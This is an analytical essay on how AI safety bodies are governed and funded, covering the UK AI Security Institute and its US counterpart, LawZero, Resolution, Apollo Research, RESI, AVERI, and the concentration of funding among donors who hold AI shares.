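Ministers have used their power over the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) several times. In February 2025 they renamed it from the AI Safety Institute. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* gives the official reason, to reflect a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the science and technology department that AISI belonged to. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, according to the government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*. The Institute for Government, a think tank, called the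 break-up a mistake, mainly because it scattered responsibility for technology across several departments.

The move probably gave AISI more influence. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also advise the prime minister's AI Taskforce on security. But the taskforce is partly meant to grow the economy through AI. The Cabinet Office also leads AI adoption across the civil service, so an AISI researcher who finds a serious fault in a model may be criticising something that colleagues want to buy.

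AISI has recruited better than most public bodies. It adds a technical allowance to the basic civil service salary, and has advertised packages of up to £145,000 for senior researchers. That is less than the labs pay, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with bringing top technical people into government. It can offer them early access to models and the chance to influence policy. Some leave, and former staff have founded a new organisation, Resolution.

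The labs have agreed to let AISI staff test models before release. The staff tell the lab what they found so that it can fix any problems. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that these tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities. But no law requires a lab to take part, and in September 2026 the arrangement broke down for a reason unrelated to AISI's work.

The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an American official's explanation: "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI, saying it was working with the US government to widen access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic hadn't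 submitted a model.

The Trump administration then changed its mind, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), and AISI regained access after 17 days. On 12 October the British government confirmed in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that AISI was evaluating the latest models. AISI had done nothing to offend either company, so being polite to the labs wouldn't have protected it.

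The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of MPs, wants the law to change. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British rules, including the lack of any legal power to obtain models or stop a release. It also notes that most leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model there, but a lab could then delay its British release or skip it.

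### What AISI publishes

AISI has never promised to publish all its results. In 2024 it said it would release a selection, leaving out proprietary, sensitive or national security information. In its first published evaluations, in May of that year, it identified the models by colour instead of name. Readers learned that some models could answer chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training, but not which company had made them. AISI has since named the models in many of its reports.

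AISI gave its most striking public warning so far in de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated 29 November 2026. AISI's directors were highly uncertain, but wrote that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham read parts of the letter to MPs the next day and promised to publish it, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

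So a government institute can deliver alarming news and have a prime minister repeat it. But this news suited Burnham, who wanted to start an international conversation about AI before Britain takes over the G20 presidency. The passages he read out didn't name a company or criticise his government. A harder test would be a report that a company's model was unsafe, delivered while ministers were negotiating an investment with that company.

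Parliament provides some scrutiny, although MPs can only ask about reports they know exist. AISI appeared before MPs in October 2026, on the same day as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). A lab or a private nonprofit rarely has to answer questions like this in public.

### The Alignment Project

AISI also pays outsiders to do research. Its Alignment Project began in 2025 with £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* names the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the charity Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic among the project's backers. OpenAI has since given money too.

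Researchers apply with a proposal, and the winners do the work at their own university, nonprofit or company. At the launch, AISI offered grants of up to £1 million, so the original fund could have paid for 15 grants of the maximum size. Amazon and Anthropic provided computing power, and private investors offered venture capital to people who wanted to turn their research into a business. The fund was large for this field. Transformer estimated that Open Philanthropy, the biggest charitable funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight the year before, compared with the project's $20 million.

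The design avoids some of the problems with both universities and government institutes. A professor can keep tenure and the right to publish while using computing power that the university can't afford. The companies contribute to a common programme led by a public body, so a researcher doesn't have to ask a lab directly for support. Much alignment research doesn't need an unreleased model, so a lab can't stop it by withdrawing access.

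The Alignment Project has weaker safeguards than the Health Effects Institute, where scientists with no ties to the sponsors choose every study. The project's outside experts only advise. They include Yoshua Bengio and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, but also Zico Kolter of the OpenAI Foundation. The project could lose much of its computing power if the companies that donate it stopped. These companies have less reason to interfere with this research than with an evaluation, because a new theory of how to oversee AI is unlikely to delay an upcoming product. But they might still prefer ideas that fit the way they already build models.

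Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI should avoid becoming a research funder, because its technical staff are its most important asset and choosing projects to fund would take up their time. That concern is fair, since AISI also has to test each new model quickly. They would rather AISI helped build up Britain's AI testing industry, but an institute that helps British testing firms win contracts has a reason to overlook their mistakes.

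### The American centre

The United States and Britain both set up AI safety institutes in November 2023. The American institute, which sits inside the Commerce Department's standards agency, has since been much less stable than the British one.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | The Trump administration renames it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and tells it to focus on national security risks, standards and American competitiveness. |
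| April 2026 | A new director, Collin Burns, leaves within a week. |
| July 2026 | The next director, Chris Fall, resigns after three months. Arvind Raman, who runs the standards agency, takes over temporarily. |
| August 2026 | Members of Congress ask why the centre has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. |
| Autumn 2026 | It becomes the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. |

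Chris Fall resigned as director of CAISI after three months, and a temporary director replaced him (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*; Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Nobody gave a reason for his departure (24matins, 2026, *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s'en va*). The centre still had no permanent director in November.

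*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News, cites two anonymous former officials who said that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The centre gets only $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, although most of the leading labs are American.

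The disappearance of the reports is more worrying than the name changes. A researcher may object or tell a journalist if an official deletes a paragraph, but when the reports stop, outsiders can't tell whether the centre found something embarrassing, lost the staff who wrote them or is waiting for a director to approve them.

The British and American institutes began with much the same design. Both were small teams inside a government department and had no power to demand access to models. AISI has done better mainly because three prime ministers in a row, from two parties, have supported it. Burnham publicly credited Rishi Sunak, a Conservative opponent, with founding it. A future prime minister could treat AISI as the White House has treated the American centre, without changing any law.

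Parliament could stop ministers from quietly withholding AISI's reports by passing a law that gives its directors fixed terms and a duty to publish. It did something similar for official statistics in 2007, when people suspected governments of tampering with the figures, by creating an independent authority that answers to Parliament instead of to ministers. A law of this kind wouldn't make a foreign lab cooperate with AISI.

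### The two homes compared

| Governance feature | University group | Government institute |
|---|---|---|
| Who may receive the surplus | Nobody, though professors may earn money from companies | Nobody; unspent money normally stays with the state |
| Who appoints and removes the leaders | The university or department | Ministers or senior officials |
| Who pays | The university pays permanent professors; grants pay most other researchers | Taxpayers, through budgets that politicians set |
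| Who can stop publication | Usually nobody, though sponsors can often delay it | Officials and ministers; labs may also restrict it in access agreements |
| Models and computing power | Mostly open models and whatever a donor provides | Early access and better equipment, but labs can withdraw the access |
| Protection for staff who dissent | Strong with tenure, weak without it | Civil service employment rights, but strict limits on speaking publicly |
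| Who can change the rules and keep the assets | The university, which can close the group | The government, often without a new law |
| Who can enforce the mission in court | Hardly anyone | Hardly anyone, unless a law sets out the institute's duties |

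## Independent safety organisations started or restructured since 2025

Several founders of new safety organisations previously worked in government, universities or frontier AI labs. Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) before starting Resolution. Daniel Murfet, a co-founder of Resolution, had earlier given up a tenured post in mathematics. Adam Tauman Kalai left OpenAI's safety staff to help start RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence. These founders no longer answer to a minister, a university or a frontier lab, so they have to decide who, if anyone, can overrule them.

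These organisations have published much more about their research than about those decisions. The table compares LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit in Montréal; Resolution, a nonprofit with its main office in Berkeley; and Apollo Research, which became a public benefit corporation (PBC) in January 2026. "Not stated" means the rule doesn't appear in the organisation's main announcements, though it may exist in a charter, a contract or a staff handbook.

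| Governance feature | LawZero | Resolution | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may receive the surplus | Nobody who controls it | Nobody who controls it | Shareholders |
| Who appoints and removes the board | Not stated; it named six directors in January 2026 | Not stated | Not stated; independent "mission directors" get the third and sixth seats |
| Who pays | Foundations, individual donors, and the Canadian and German governments | One foundation at first | Investors, customers and some donors |
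| Who can stop publication | Not stated; the board will help decide how to share results | Staff publish by default after a review for misuse; reviewers not stated | Not stated |
| Models and computing power | Its own computing infrastructure in Canada | Grant money for computing; may need labs' permission to use the newest models | Agreements with labs |
| Protection for staff who dissent | Not stated | Not stated, but research directors choose their own direction | Not stated |
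| Who can change the rules and keep the assets | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated; the company paid the nonprofit for its intellectual property |
| Who can enforce the mission in court | Not stated | Mainly the state attorney general, if it is a charity | Generally the shareholders |

None of the three has announced who can amend its rules, how a director can be removed, or what happens to a researcher who objects to a decision. People need these rules during a dispute, when they are unlikely to agree on what the rules should be.

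Some of this should become public in time. Most American charities file a public tax return every year, in which they list their directors and report whether they have written policies on whistleblowers and conflicts of interest. A PBC with no publicly traded shares has no similar duty. Anthropic had to disclose its rules when it sold shares to the public, but a small testing company may never sell shares that way. Any of these organisations could post its bylaws now at almost no cost.

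### LawZero's board

LawZero (2025) began with more than 15 researchers working on what Bengio calls Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict the world instead of acting in it. Bengio thinks it would be less likely to deceive people because it would have no goals of its own, and that people could use it to oversee AI agents. LawZero said it chose to be a nonprofit to insulate itself from "market and government pressures".

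Bengio doesn't think a technical solution is enough, because someone could use even a safe method for political ends. Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*, reports that Bengio wants the board to help decide whom to work with, how to share results and how to keep the work from becoming "a tool of domination". In his 2023 essay, Bengio had left open who would govern such a lab.

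LawZero (2026) named its first directors in January:

- Maria Eitel, the chair, founded the Nike Foundation.
- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and had been a judge on California's Supreme Court.
- Yuval Noah Harari is a historian and bestselling author.
- John Rose used to run Rolls-Royce.
- Valérie Pisano runs Mila, a Quebec AI institute.
- Bengio is LawZero's co-president and scientific director.

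LawZero also created a Global Advisory Council, whose first two members were Stefan Löfven and Jacinda Ardern, former prime ministers of Sweden and New Zealand. They are unpaid, and LawZero hasn't said that they can block anything.

Bengio founded Mila, which incubated LawZero and later became its operating partner, so two of the six directors had close ties to management. The other four could outvote those two. This gives them more power than outsiders have on most start-up boards, as long as Bengio or someone else inside LawZero can't replace them.

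The four are well suited to decisions about governments and partners, but none of them is an AI researcher. If Scientist AI weren't working, they would probably have to learn it from its inventor or from people who work for him. Bengio told Goldman that people at the frontier labs "don't even allow certain thoughts to arise" when those thoughts threaten their self-image, and admitted having done the same in the past. The founder of a nonprofit could also avoid such thoughts. To guard against this, the board could pay outside researchers to look for flaws in the method and report directly to it. LawZero already has links to possible reviewers, since its *Team* page lists the heads of two evaluators, METR and Transluce.

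### A director with a second role at Anthropic

Cuéllar served both LawZero and Anthropic for at least six weeks in early 2026. On 21 January, six days after LawZero announced its board, Anthropic (2026) announced that he had joined its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's directors. LawZero's *Rt. Hon. Dame Jacinda Ardern, Former Prime Minister of New Zealand* (2026) still listed him as a director on 5 March.

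Cuéllar later left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, in charge of its policy work and government relations. The San Francisco Daily Journal's *Former Justice Cuéllar joins Anthropic as global affairs chief* (2026) reported the move on 6 August. LawZero's team page listed one fewer director in June than in January, but it isn't clear whether he was the one who left.

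There is no sign that the overlap affected any decision, and Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, but they have a duty to help it achieve its mission. Anthropic might want to use LawZero's method, work with its researchers or hire them, and LawZero's board exists partly to decide whom LawZero works with. A director with both roles would have to leave the room whenever the board discussed Anthropic, which could happen often if LawZero's work succeeds.

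His later job points to a problem that a declaration of interests doesn't solve. Directors who might one day work for a frontier lab have a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if they own no shares and have had no offer. An organisation can ask its directors to wait a year before taking a lab's money, but some good candidates would refuse to join on those terms, especially if the post is unpaid.

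### Government money at LawZero

LawZero secured C$300 million from Canada and Germany in September 2026, according to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026). LawZero describes the funding as a commitment of up to C$300 million. It plans to open a Berlin office and build computing infrastructure in Canada with two Canadian data centre companies. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the investment would help ensure that the next generation of AI is built "on Canadian terms".

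By December, LawZero described itself on its home page as insulated from "market pressures", having dropped the words "and government" that were in its launch announcement. The shorter claim is more accurate, but it still needs some qualification because the same page mentions support from Nvidia, which makes more money when frontier labs buy more chips.

Accepting government money can be reasonable for LawZero. Its research is expensive, and two government funders are safer than one because they may not want the same favour at the same time. LawZero will be much better protected if its funding agreements include the ban Bengio proposed in 2023 on using such research for dominance, and if the project can survive either government withdrawing.

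### Why Resolution stayed outside the labs

Resolution brings together researchers from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. They aim to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. The organisation launched as Sequent, but Irving explains in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that they renamed it two weeks later because a friend had just founded a start-up with the same name.

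Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, the founders want reasons to believe it will behave well in situations nobody can test in advance. They don't know of any single approach likely to provide this, so they plan to pursue several at once, combining theory with experiments. They think one large organisation will make faster progress than several small ones. If separate groups share ideas only every six months and superintelligence is three years away, each group gets about six chances to learn from the others.

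Joining a frontier lab would have given them access to models, better security and a view of how training works. They stayed outside because, if they find only obstacles, they want to be free to say so loudly. They also think that safety research inside the labs has narrowed to a few mostly experimental approaches, and that urgent work on the next model would pull them away from anything else.

The first reason looks stronger after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, whatever those researchers did. The second is consistent with existing evidence. Klinger and colleagues found that company research covers a narrower range of topics than university research, but they studied AI research in general, not safety research.

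Resolution still depends on the labs after leaving them, because it plans to automate much of its research with their models. Anyone can pay to use the public models, but labs now withhold some of their best ones for long periods. The founders expect to need strong security before a lab will share one of these. They give this as another reason for being large, since ten small groups would each have to pay for the same protection.

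### Semi-autonomous research directors

The founders worry that their organisation could also become too uniform. They plan to appoint a few research directors, who will choose the direction, hires and culture of their areas and report to Irving. Aghion and colleagues' model of research supports this choice, because most of the work is far from practical use and paying people to follow orders would gain little.

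Resolution's agent foundations team, which studies what it means mathematically for a system to have goals and make choices, has already tested this freedom in a small way. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, its members wrote that joining was not "a moral or technical endorsement" of everything else at Resolution. They were concerned that research on automation might speed up AI in general, leaving less time to make it safe. They expect to disagree with other teams' priorities at times, and Resolution plans to publish some of the discussion.

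It is a good sign that new staff could write this publicly, but a team has the most bargaining power when it is deciding whether to join, and much less two years later if its research is going badly. The power to choose whom to hire doesn't make directors independent if Irving can cut their budgets at will. A promise of two years' funding for each area, with a written reason if it ends early, would make their autonomy more secure.

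Resolution's default is to publish openly and quickly, after checking whether a result could help someone do harm. This is clearer than anything LawZero or Apollo has announced about publication. But if a paper might embarrass its reviewers, they could easily withhold it by calling it dangerous, and outsiders couldn't check that claim without seeing the paper. Resolution could put an outsider on the review and report each year how many papers it held back.

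Resolution's growth also takes staff from other organisations. AISI lost its chief scientist and several people who had run its Alignment Project. Resolution's founders acknowledge that they are recruiting from a small pool of experienced researchers and don't plan to train many beginners. They may give some money to other groups to make up for this.

### Apollo Research sells safety tools

Apollo Research studies whether AI models deceive people and tests unreleased models for frontier labs. When it left its fiscal sponsor and became a public benefit corporation, it set up a product team to sell safety tools, starting with software that monitors AI coding agents. It raised money from investors led by the venture firm 50Y, and still expects donors to pay for part of its research and its AI governance work.

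The new company hired an outside firm to value the nonprofit's intellectual property and paid the full amount. Without that payment, shareholders would have received for free what donors had funded. Apollo had said publicly since 2023 that it might become a company, so donors had some warning.

The process had weaknesses that another founder could avoid. The buyer chose the valuer, and people leaving a nonprofit to run the buyer have a reason to prefer a low price. It would be safer for the nonprofit's sponsor, or someone staying with the nonprofit, to choose the valuer and approve the sale. Apollo's announcement also left out the price and the valuer's name.

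A fair price for intellectual property can cover only a small part of the value that a nonprofit transfers to a new company. Suppose donors spend $10 million building a research group. An expert values its software and data at $1 million, but investors value the new company at $20 million because of its staff, reputation and relationships with the labs. The nonprofit gets $1 million, and most of the rest goes to the shareholders. The donors haven't necessarily lost anything, since they received the research they paid for and the staff could have left anyway. But the nonprofit could ask for shares as well as cash, as OpenAI's nonprofit did on a much larger scale.

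Apollo hadn't decided what would happen to the nonprofit when it announced the change. It aimed to spend the remaining money on the original mission, for example by supporting other people's work on evaluations.

### What a mission seat can block

Apollo's first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Mission directors, who are allowed to put the mission first, hold one of the board's three seats now and will hold two if the board grows to six.

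How much this achieves depends on how the board votes. Suppose that every director attends and has one vote, that a motion needs more than half the votes, and that nobody can break a tie. The mission directors would then need this much help from the others:

| Size of board | Mission seats | Allies needed to block a motion | Allies needed to pass one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
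| 4 | 1 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Mission directors can't block anything by themselves, whatever the size of the board. On a board of three, the other two can outvote Kokotajlo on every decision. On a board of six, the other four can outvote both mission directors, but if one of the four joins them, the vote is 3–3 and the motion fails. If the chair could break ties, the mission directors might need a second ally.

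Mission directors are weakest on a board of five, where there is still only one of them, who needs two allies to form a majority. If Apollo adds its directors one at a time, it will pass through this stage, perhaps just as new investors are asking for seats. It could avoid the problem by making the fifth seat, rather than the sixth, a mission seat.

Mission directors would have more power with the same seats under a different voting rule. If some decisions needed three quarters of the board, one mission director could block them on a board of three, and two could block them on a board of six. One mission director still couldn't block them on a board of four or five. It would be simpler to list a few decisions that always need a mission director's consent, such as selling the company, changing its purpose or letting a client edit a report.

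Even without a veto, a mission director can ask difficult questions, see internal documents, and resign in public. Kokotajlo has already left one AI company over its conduct, so a threat to resign would be credible. But shareholders in most American companies can dismiss a director by majority vote, and Apollo hasn't stated whether they can dismiss this one. Apollo has said it is still working on other governance rules. A rule on who appoints and removes mission directors would probably help more than a second board seat.

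### An institute for proofs and an institute for audits

RESI's founders are Shafi Goldwasser, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Kalai. Goldwasser won a Turing Award for work in cryptography, and Vaikuntanathan is also a cryptographer. They want RESI to do for AI what cryptographers did for secret codes. People once designed a code and patched it after someone broke it. Modern cryptographers first define what "secure" means, then look for a method that they can prove meets the definition under stated assumptions.

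This kind of research needs less trust than an evaluation, because another mathematician or a computer can check a proof without knowing who paid for it. Nobody could secretly remove the dangerous part of a proof without invalidating the rest. Readers still have to judge whether the assumptions fit a real AI system, and RESI's choice of problems could favour a funder.

RESI's rules reflect its founders' academic background. The leaders of each working group will decide how to organise it, and researchers will share ideas early instead of racing to publish first. RESI promises to protect the credit of junior researchers, who risk the most by sharing early because they don't yet have a reputation. Visitors will keep the institute in touch with the frontier labs, which should help its ideas reach the labs but could also bring the labs' assumptions into RESI.

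RESI's donation page carries the logo of the Edward Charles Foundation, which may be its fiscal sponsor. If so, when RESI wants to become a separate legal entity, it will face the same decision Apollo faced.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) promotes outside audits of frontier labs and works on standards for those audits, but doesn't carry them out. Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI working mainly on policy, launched it in January 2026. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) describes AVERI's proposal for four levels of audit. At the lowest level, outsiders run some tests with limited access, much as they do now. The highest level would be thorough enough for countries to rely on in a treaty.

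AVERI has no audit clients, so it can recommend strict standards without worrying about its own sales. An organisation that both wrote the standards and sold the audits would be tempted to require the kinds of audit it was good at. AVERI's funders still have interests. One of them, the AI Underwriting Company, is an insurer that writes its own standards and sees audits as a way to check that AI companies comply with them. An insurer loses money when a risky company looks safe, so it seems to have a good reason to want strict audits, but it may care more about insurable accidents than about catastrophes that no insurer could pay for.

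AVERI has also accepted gifts from current and former employees of frontier labs, though not from executives. Brundage says these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability, but they may own shares in the labs. Each donor would have little influence if the gifts were many and small, so AVERI could reassure readers by publishing the total and the largest single gift.

When it launched, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted to fund 14 staff for two years. That would pay a full staff for about 14 months, so AVERI would need to please new donors fairly soon.

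### The case for a company

Apollo's main argument for becoming a company is that a nonprofit would struggle to keep up with demand. Investors can pay for engineers and salespeople years before a company makes a profit, whereas many donors give one grant at a time and expect research in return.

This argument is weaker now that donors give much larger sums. Resolution won a grant of up to $160 million from a single foundation, and LawZero has its commitment from two governments. But Bengio and Irving were already leading figures in the field. AVERI had raised only about half of a far smaller budget, despite its founder's long experience at OpenAI. A lesser-known founder, or one whose product sounds dull to donors, may still find investors easier to convince than donors.

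Companies can also offer staff shares. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution promises pay well above nonprofit and academic norms but says it won't match frontier labs' equity. A small PBC probably can't match it either, because shares in an unproven testing company are worth much less than shares in Anthropic. Shares give staff a reason to stay, but also to want whatever raises the share price. At OpenAI in 2023, the staff's stake in the company may have helped defeat its board.

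The best argument for setting up a safety organisation as a company is that customers can be good judges of some products. A bank that buys software to monitor its coding agents will suffer if the software misses something, so it will switch if it finds a better tool. This makes the bank a much more useful critic than a donor who reads an annual report.

### Conflicts of interest in testing and selling

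A for-profit form suits safety tools better than evaluations, because a lab that pays for an evaluation may prefer a lenient one, and the people who rely on the result are not the customer. Apollo does both kinds of work, and has said it will look for its first tool customers among companies at the frontier of AI agents. One of its teams could be evaluating a lab while another tries to sell that lab tools.

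Glaeser and Shleifer's model illustrates the danger. In the earlier example, a lab cut next year's contract by 1 for every unit of quality in the evaluation, and quality fell from 2 to 1 in the firm and from 4 to 3 in the nonprofit. If the lab is also considering buying the evaluator's software, a harsh report might cost the evaluator twice as much. Quality then falls to 0 in the firm and 2 in the nonprofit. These numbers are hypothetical and don't measure anything about Apollo, whose staff may care much more about quality than the founder in the example.

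Selling tools could also make an evaluator more willing to offend labs, provided it finds enough other customers. If three labs supply 80% of its income, losing one could mean dismissing a quarter of its staff. It would be much less exposed if that 80% came from hundreds of banks and software companies. Apollo plans to sell to a broader market later. The risky period is early on, when the company has few customers, most of them are labs, and its investors are waiting to see whether the product sells.

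Apollo says its product arm is separate from its research. That helps if the sales team can't see unpublished findings and evaluators' pay doesn't depend on sales, but the same board and shareholders still benefit from both. A founder could separate them further by keeping evaluations in a nonprofit and selling tools through a company that the nonprofit owns. OpenAI's history suggests that the nonprofit may lose control as the company grows. The risk is smaller if the company can cover its costs from sales and doesn't need billions of dollars from investors.

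Nonprofits have conflicts of interest too. Resolution has one funder for now, and a director who needs a grant renewed may be as reluctant to criticise a donor's favourite theory as a salesperson is to criticise a client's model. But the donor usually isn't the organisation being tested. That seems to me a decisive reason for an evaluator to be a nonprofit, unless its paying customers would mostly be companies it will never evaluate.

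Founders who are unsure whether to form a nonprofit or a company can start as a nonprofit and keep both options, as long as they tell donors that they may later sell its assets to a company and agree in advance how to set the price. Apollo's nonprofit made such a sale. Converting in the other direction is rarely possible, because a company's shareholders would have to give up what they paid for.

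### Whether a stated purpose binds anyone

A public benefit corporation (PBC) states its public purpose in its charter. Anthropic's charter commits the company to building advanced AI "responsibly" and for humanity's long-term good, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Few decisions would clearly violate this purpose. Rushing out a model and delaying it could both count as responsible development, so directors could change course without amending the purpose.

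A narrower purpose is harder to reinterpret, but the company can amend it. In Delaware, where most American start-ups with venture investors register, an amendment normally needs the board's approval and a majority of the shares. Until 2020, a public benefit corporation (PBC) there needed two thirds of its shares to become an ordinary company, but now it needs only a simple majority. Founders who hold 55% of the votes and control the board can therefore make a promise and remove it soon afterwards.

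A higher threshold helps only if the remaining shares are held by people who support the mission. Suppose a change needs 80% of the votes, the founders have 55% and investors have 45%. The investors can now stop the founders from weakening or strengthening the mission, and they may be the ones asking to weaken it.

Enforcement has a similar problem. In Delaware, only shareholders with at least 2% of a private PBC's shares can sue its directors for failing to balance profit and purpose. People harmed by a dangerous model can't sue on that ground, and neither can a donor who funded the company's early research or a mission director who owns no shares.

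Directors of a nonprofit can often rewrite its purpose too, and many American charities have boards that choose their own successors. Directors generally can't spend a gift made for one purpose on another, and if a tax-exempt charity closes, its remaining assets must go to charitable or public uses. But the legal definition of a charitable purpose is very broad. A safety charity could legally switch to teaching schoolchildren to use AI, though it would still have to spend gifts made specifically for safety research on that research.

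An organisation's purpose is useful even if its founder and board can change it. It attracts staff who believe in it and may leave if it changes, and an amendment leaves a record that journalists and donors can find. It also protects a director who wants to turn down a profitable but harmful contract. But it can't protect the organisation if the founder and board agree to change it, because they need no one else's consent.

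The shareholders are bound only if someone else holds a veto. A trust could own a single share that lets it block any change of purpose. A foundation could make its grant repayable if the organisation lets clients edit reports, a condition that would be easier to enforce than a general mission. Apollo could require its mission director's consent to a change of purpose, as long as the shareholders couldn't replace the director with someone more agreeable.

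## Who funds independent research and who grants access to models

Most independent safety organisations need both grants and access to frontier labs' unreleased models. A charter can't compel a donor to renew a grant or a lab to share a model, so donors and labs can restrict an organisation's work even without a seat on its board. Nonprofit status doesn't remove this dependence, because a nonprofit can refuse all payments from AI companies and still rely on wealthy donors who own shares in them.

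### One donor behind many organisations

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the biggest charitable funder of AI safety research. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that it gave more than $1 billion across all causes in 2025. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, that over $200 million came from other donors, so the couple presumably supplied about four fifths.

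Coefficient has promised Resolution $108 million, plus another $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. Resolution reports that only six weeks passed between the first conversation and the confirmed grant, and that Coefficient will be its only funder at first. According to Jack Clark in *Import AI 461*, Resolution had hoped to raise $100–150 million initially, a target that Coefficient met alone.

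The conditions concern hiring and computing rather than findings, which is a good sign. But they apply to about a third of the money, and Resolution hasn't announced who will decide whether it has met them.

Redwood Research has relied on the same donor for longer. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Coefficient helped Redwood start and still funds it. Open Philanthropy gave it $10.7 million for 18 months, and Longterm Wiki's *Redwood Research* (2026) lists another $5.3 million in June 2023. Redwood's current $36 million grant is more than twice those two grants combined.

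An organisation can have several funders and still get most of its money from one. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies weaknesses in AI systems, named five main supporters in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) and said that diversified funding made it more resilient. One of the five, Coefficient, granted it $28.675 million over three years, according to a copy of the grant record at Longterm Wiki (2026). If FAR.AI counted the whole grant and its total was only a little over $30 million, Coefficient supplied about 90% of the money.

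Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, itemises its larger donations in *Support us*. The nine from Coefficient total about $47.8 million, roughly 96% of all the donations for which Epoch gives an amount, though Epoch also earns fees from companies and governments.

Coefficient Giving also looks for people to start new organisations through *Project Tailwind*, a public call for founders. This should help useful work start sooner. But founders whose ideas don't convince Coefficient's staff have few other places to ask for $20 million.

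### Donors who own AI shares

Several of the field's donors were early investors in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led its first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz and the former Google CEO Eric Schmidt also took part. Tallinn is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences. Those two funds and Coefficient are three of FAR.AI's five named supporters. The fourth, the AI Safety Fund, gets support from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that frontier labs set up. The fifth is a Georgetown University think tank that started with a large Open Philanthropy grant.

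The investors may have sold or given away their shares since. Even so, a founder with five grants like these might think the money came from independent sources when much of it depended on the same industry doing well.

Much more money of this kind may be coming. Stan reports that Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Anthropic has now done so. Forbes estimates that roughly $300 billion could reach philanthropy over several years (cited in Fortune, 2026). Only part of it would go to AI safety, but Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) predicts tens of billions for effective altruism, a movement that has long prioritised AI safety.

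Suppose a foundation gives away 5% of its assets each year and holds 60% of its assets in AI shares. If those shares halve in price, its assets fall by 30%, and so does its grant budget. Other donors with similar holdings would have to cut back in the same year, so having several such donors would do little to protect a research organisation's funding.

Donors who own shares in an AI lab also have a reason to dislike bad news about it. If a critical report lowers the share price by 1%, a donor with $5 billion in shares loses $50 million, which is more than Redwood's whole $36 million grant. Donors who have pledged their shares to charity, as Anthropic's co-founders have done with most of theirs, still have an unselfish reason to hope that nobody finds anything wrong with the lab's models, because a lower share price would leave less money for causes such as malaria nets.

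Stan calls outside scrutiny "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", a dependence that can be defended. Epoch puts part of its own funds into AI and semiconductor stocks and argues that any gains will come "in scenarios when our work matters most". If AI stalls, Epoch has less money, but the world also needs its work less. But share prices and danger can move in opposite directions. A lab that runs short of cash may cut its safety tests first, at the same time as its critics lose their funding.

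When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, the staff of its charitable fund resigned and warned that the fund might not be able to honour many of the grants it had promised. Some of those grants were for AI safety.

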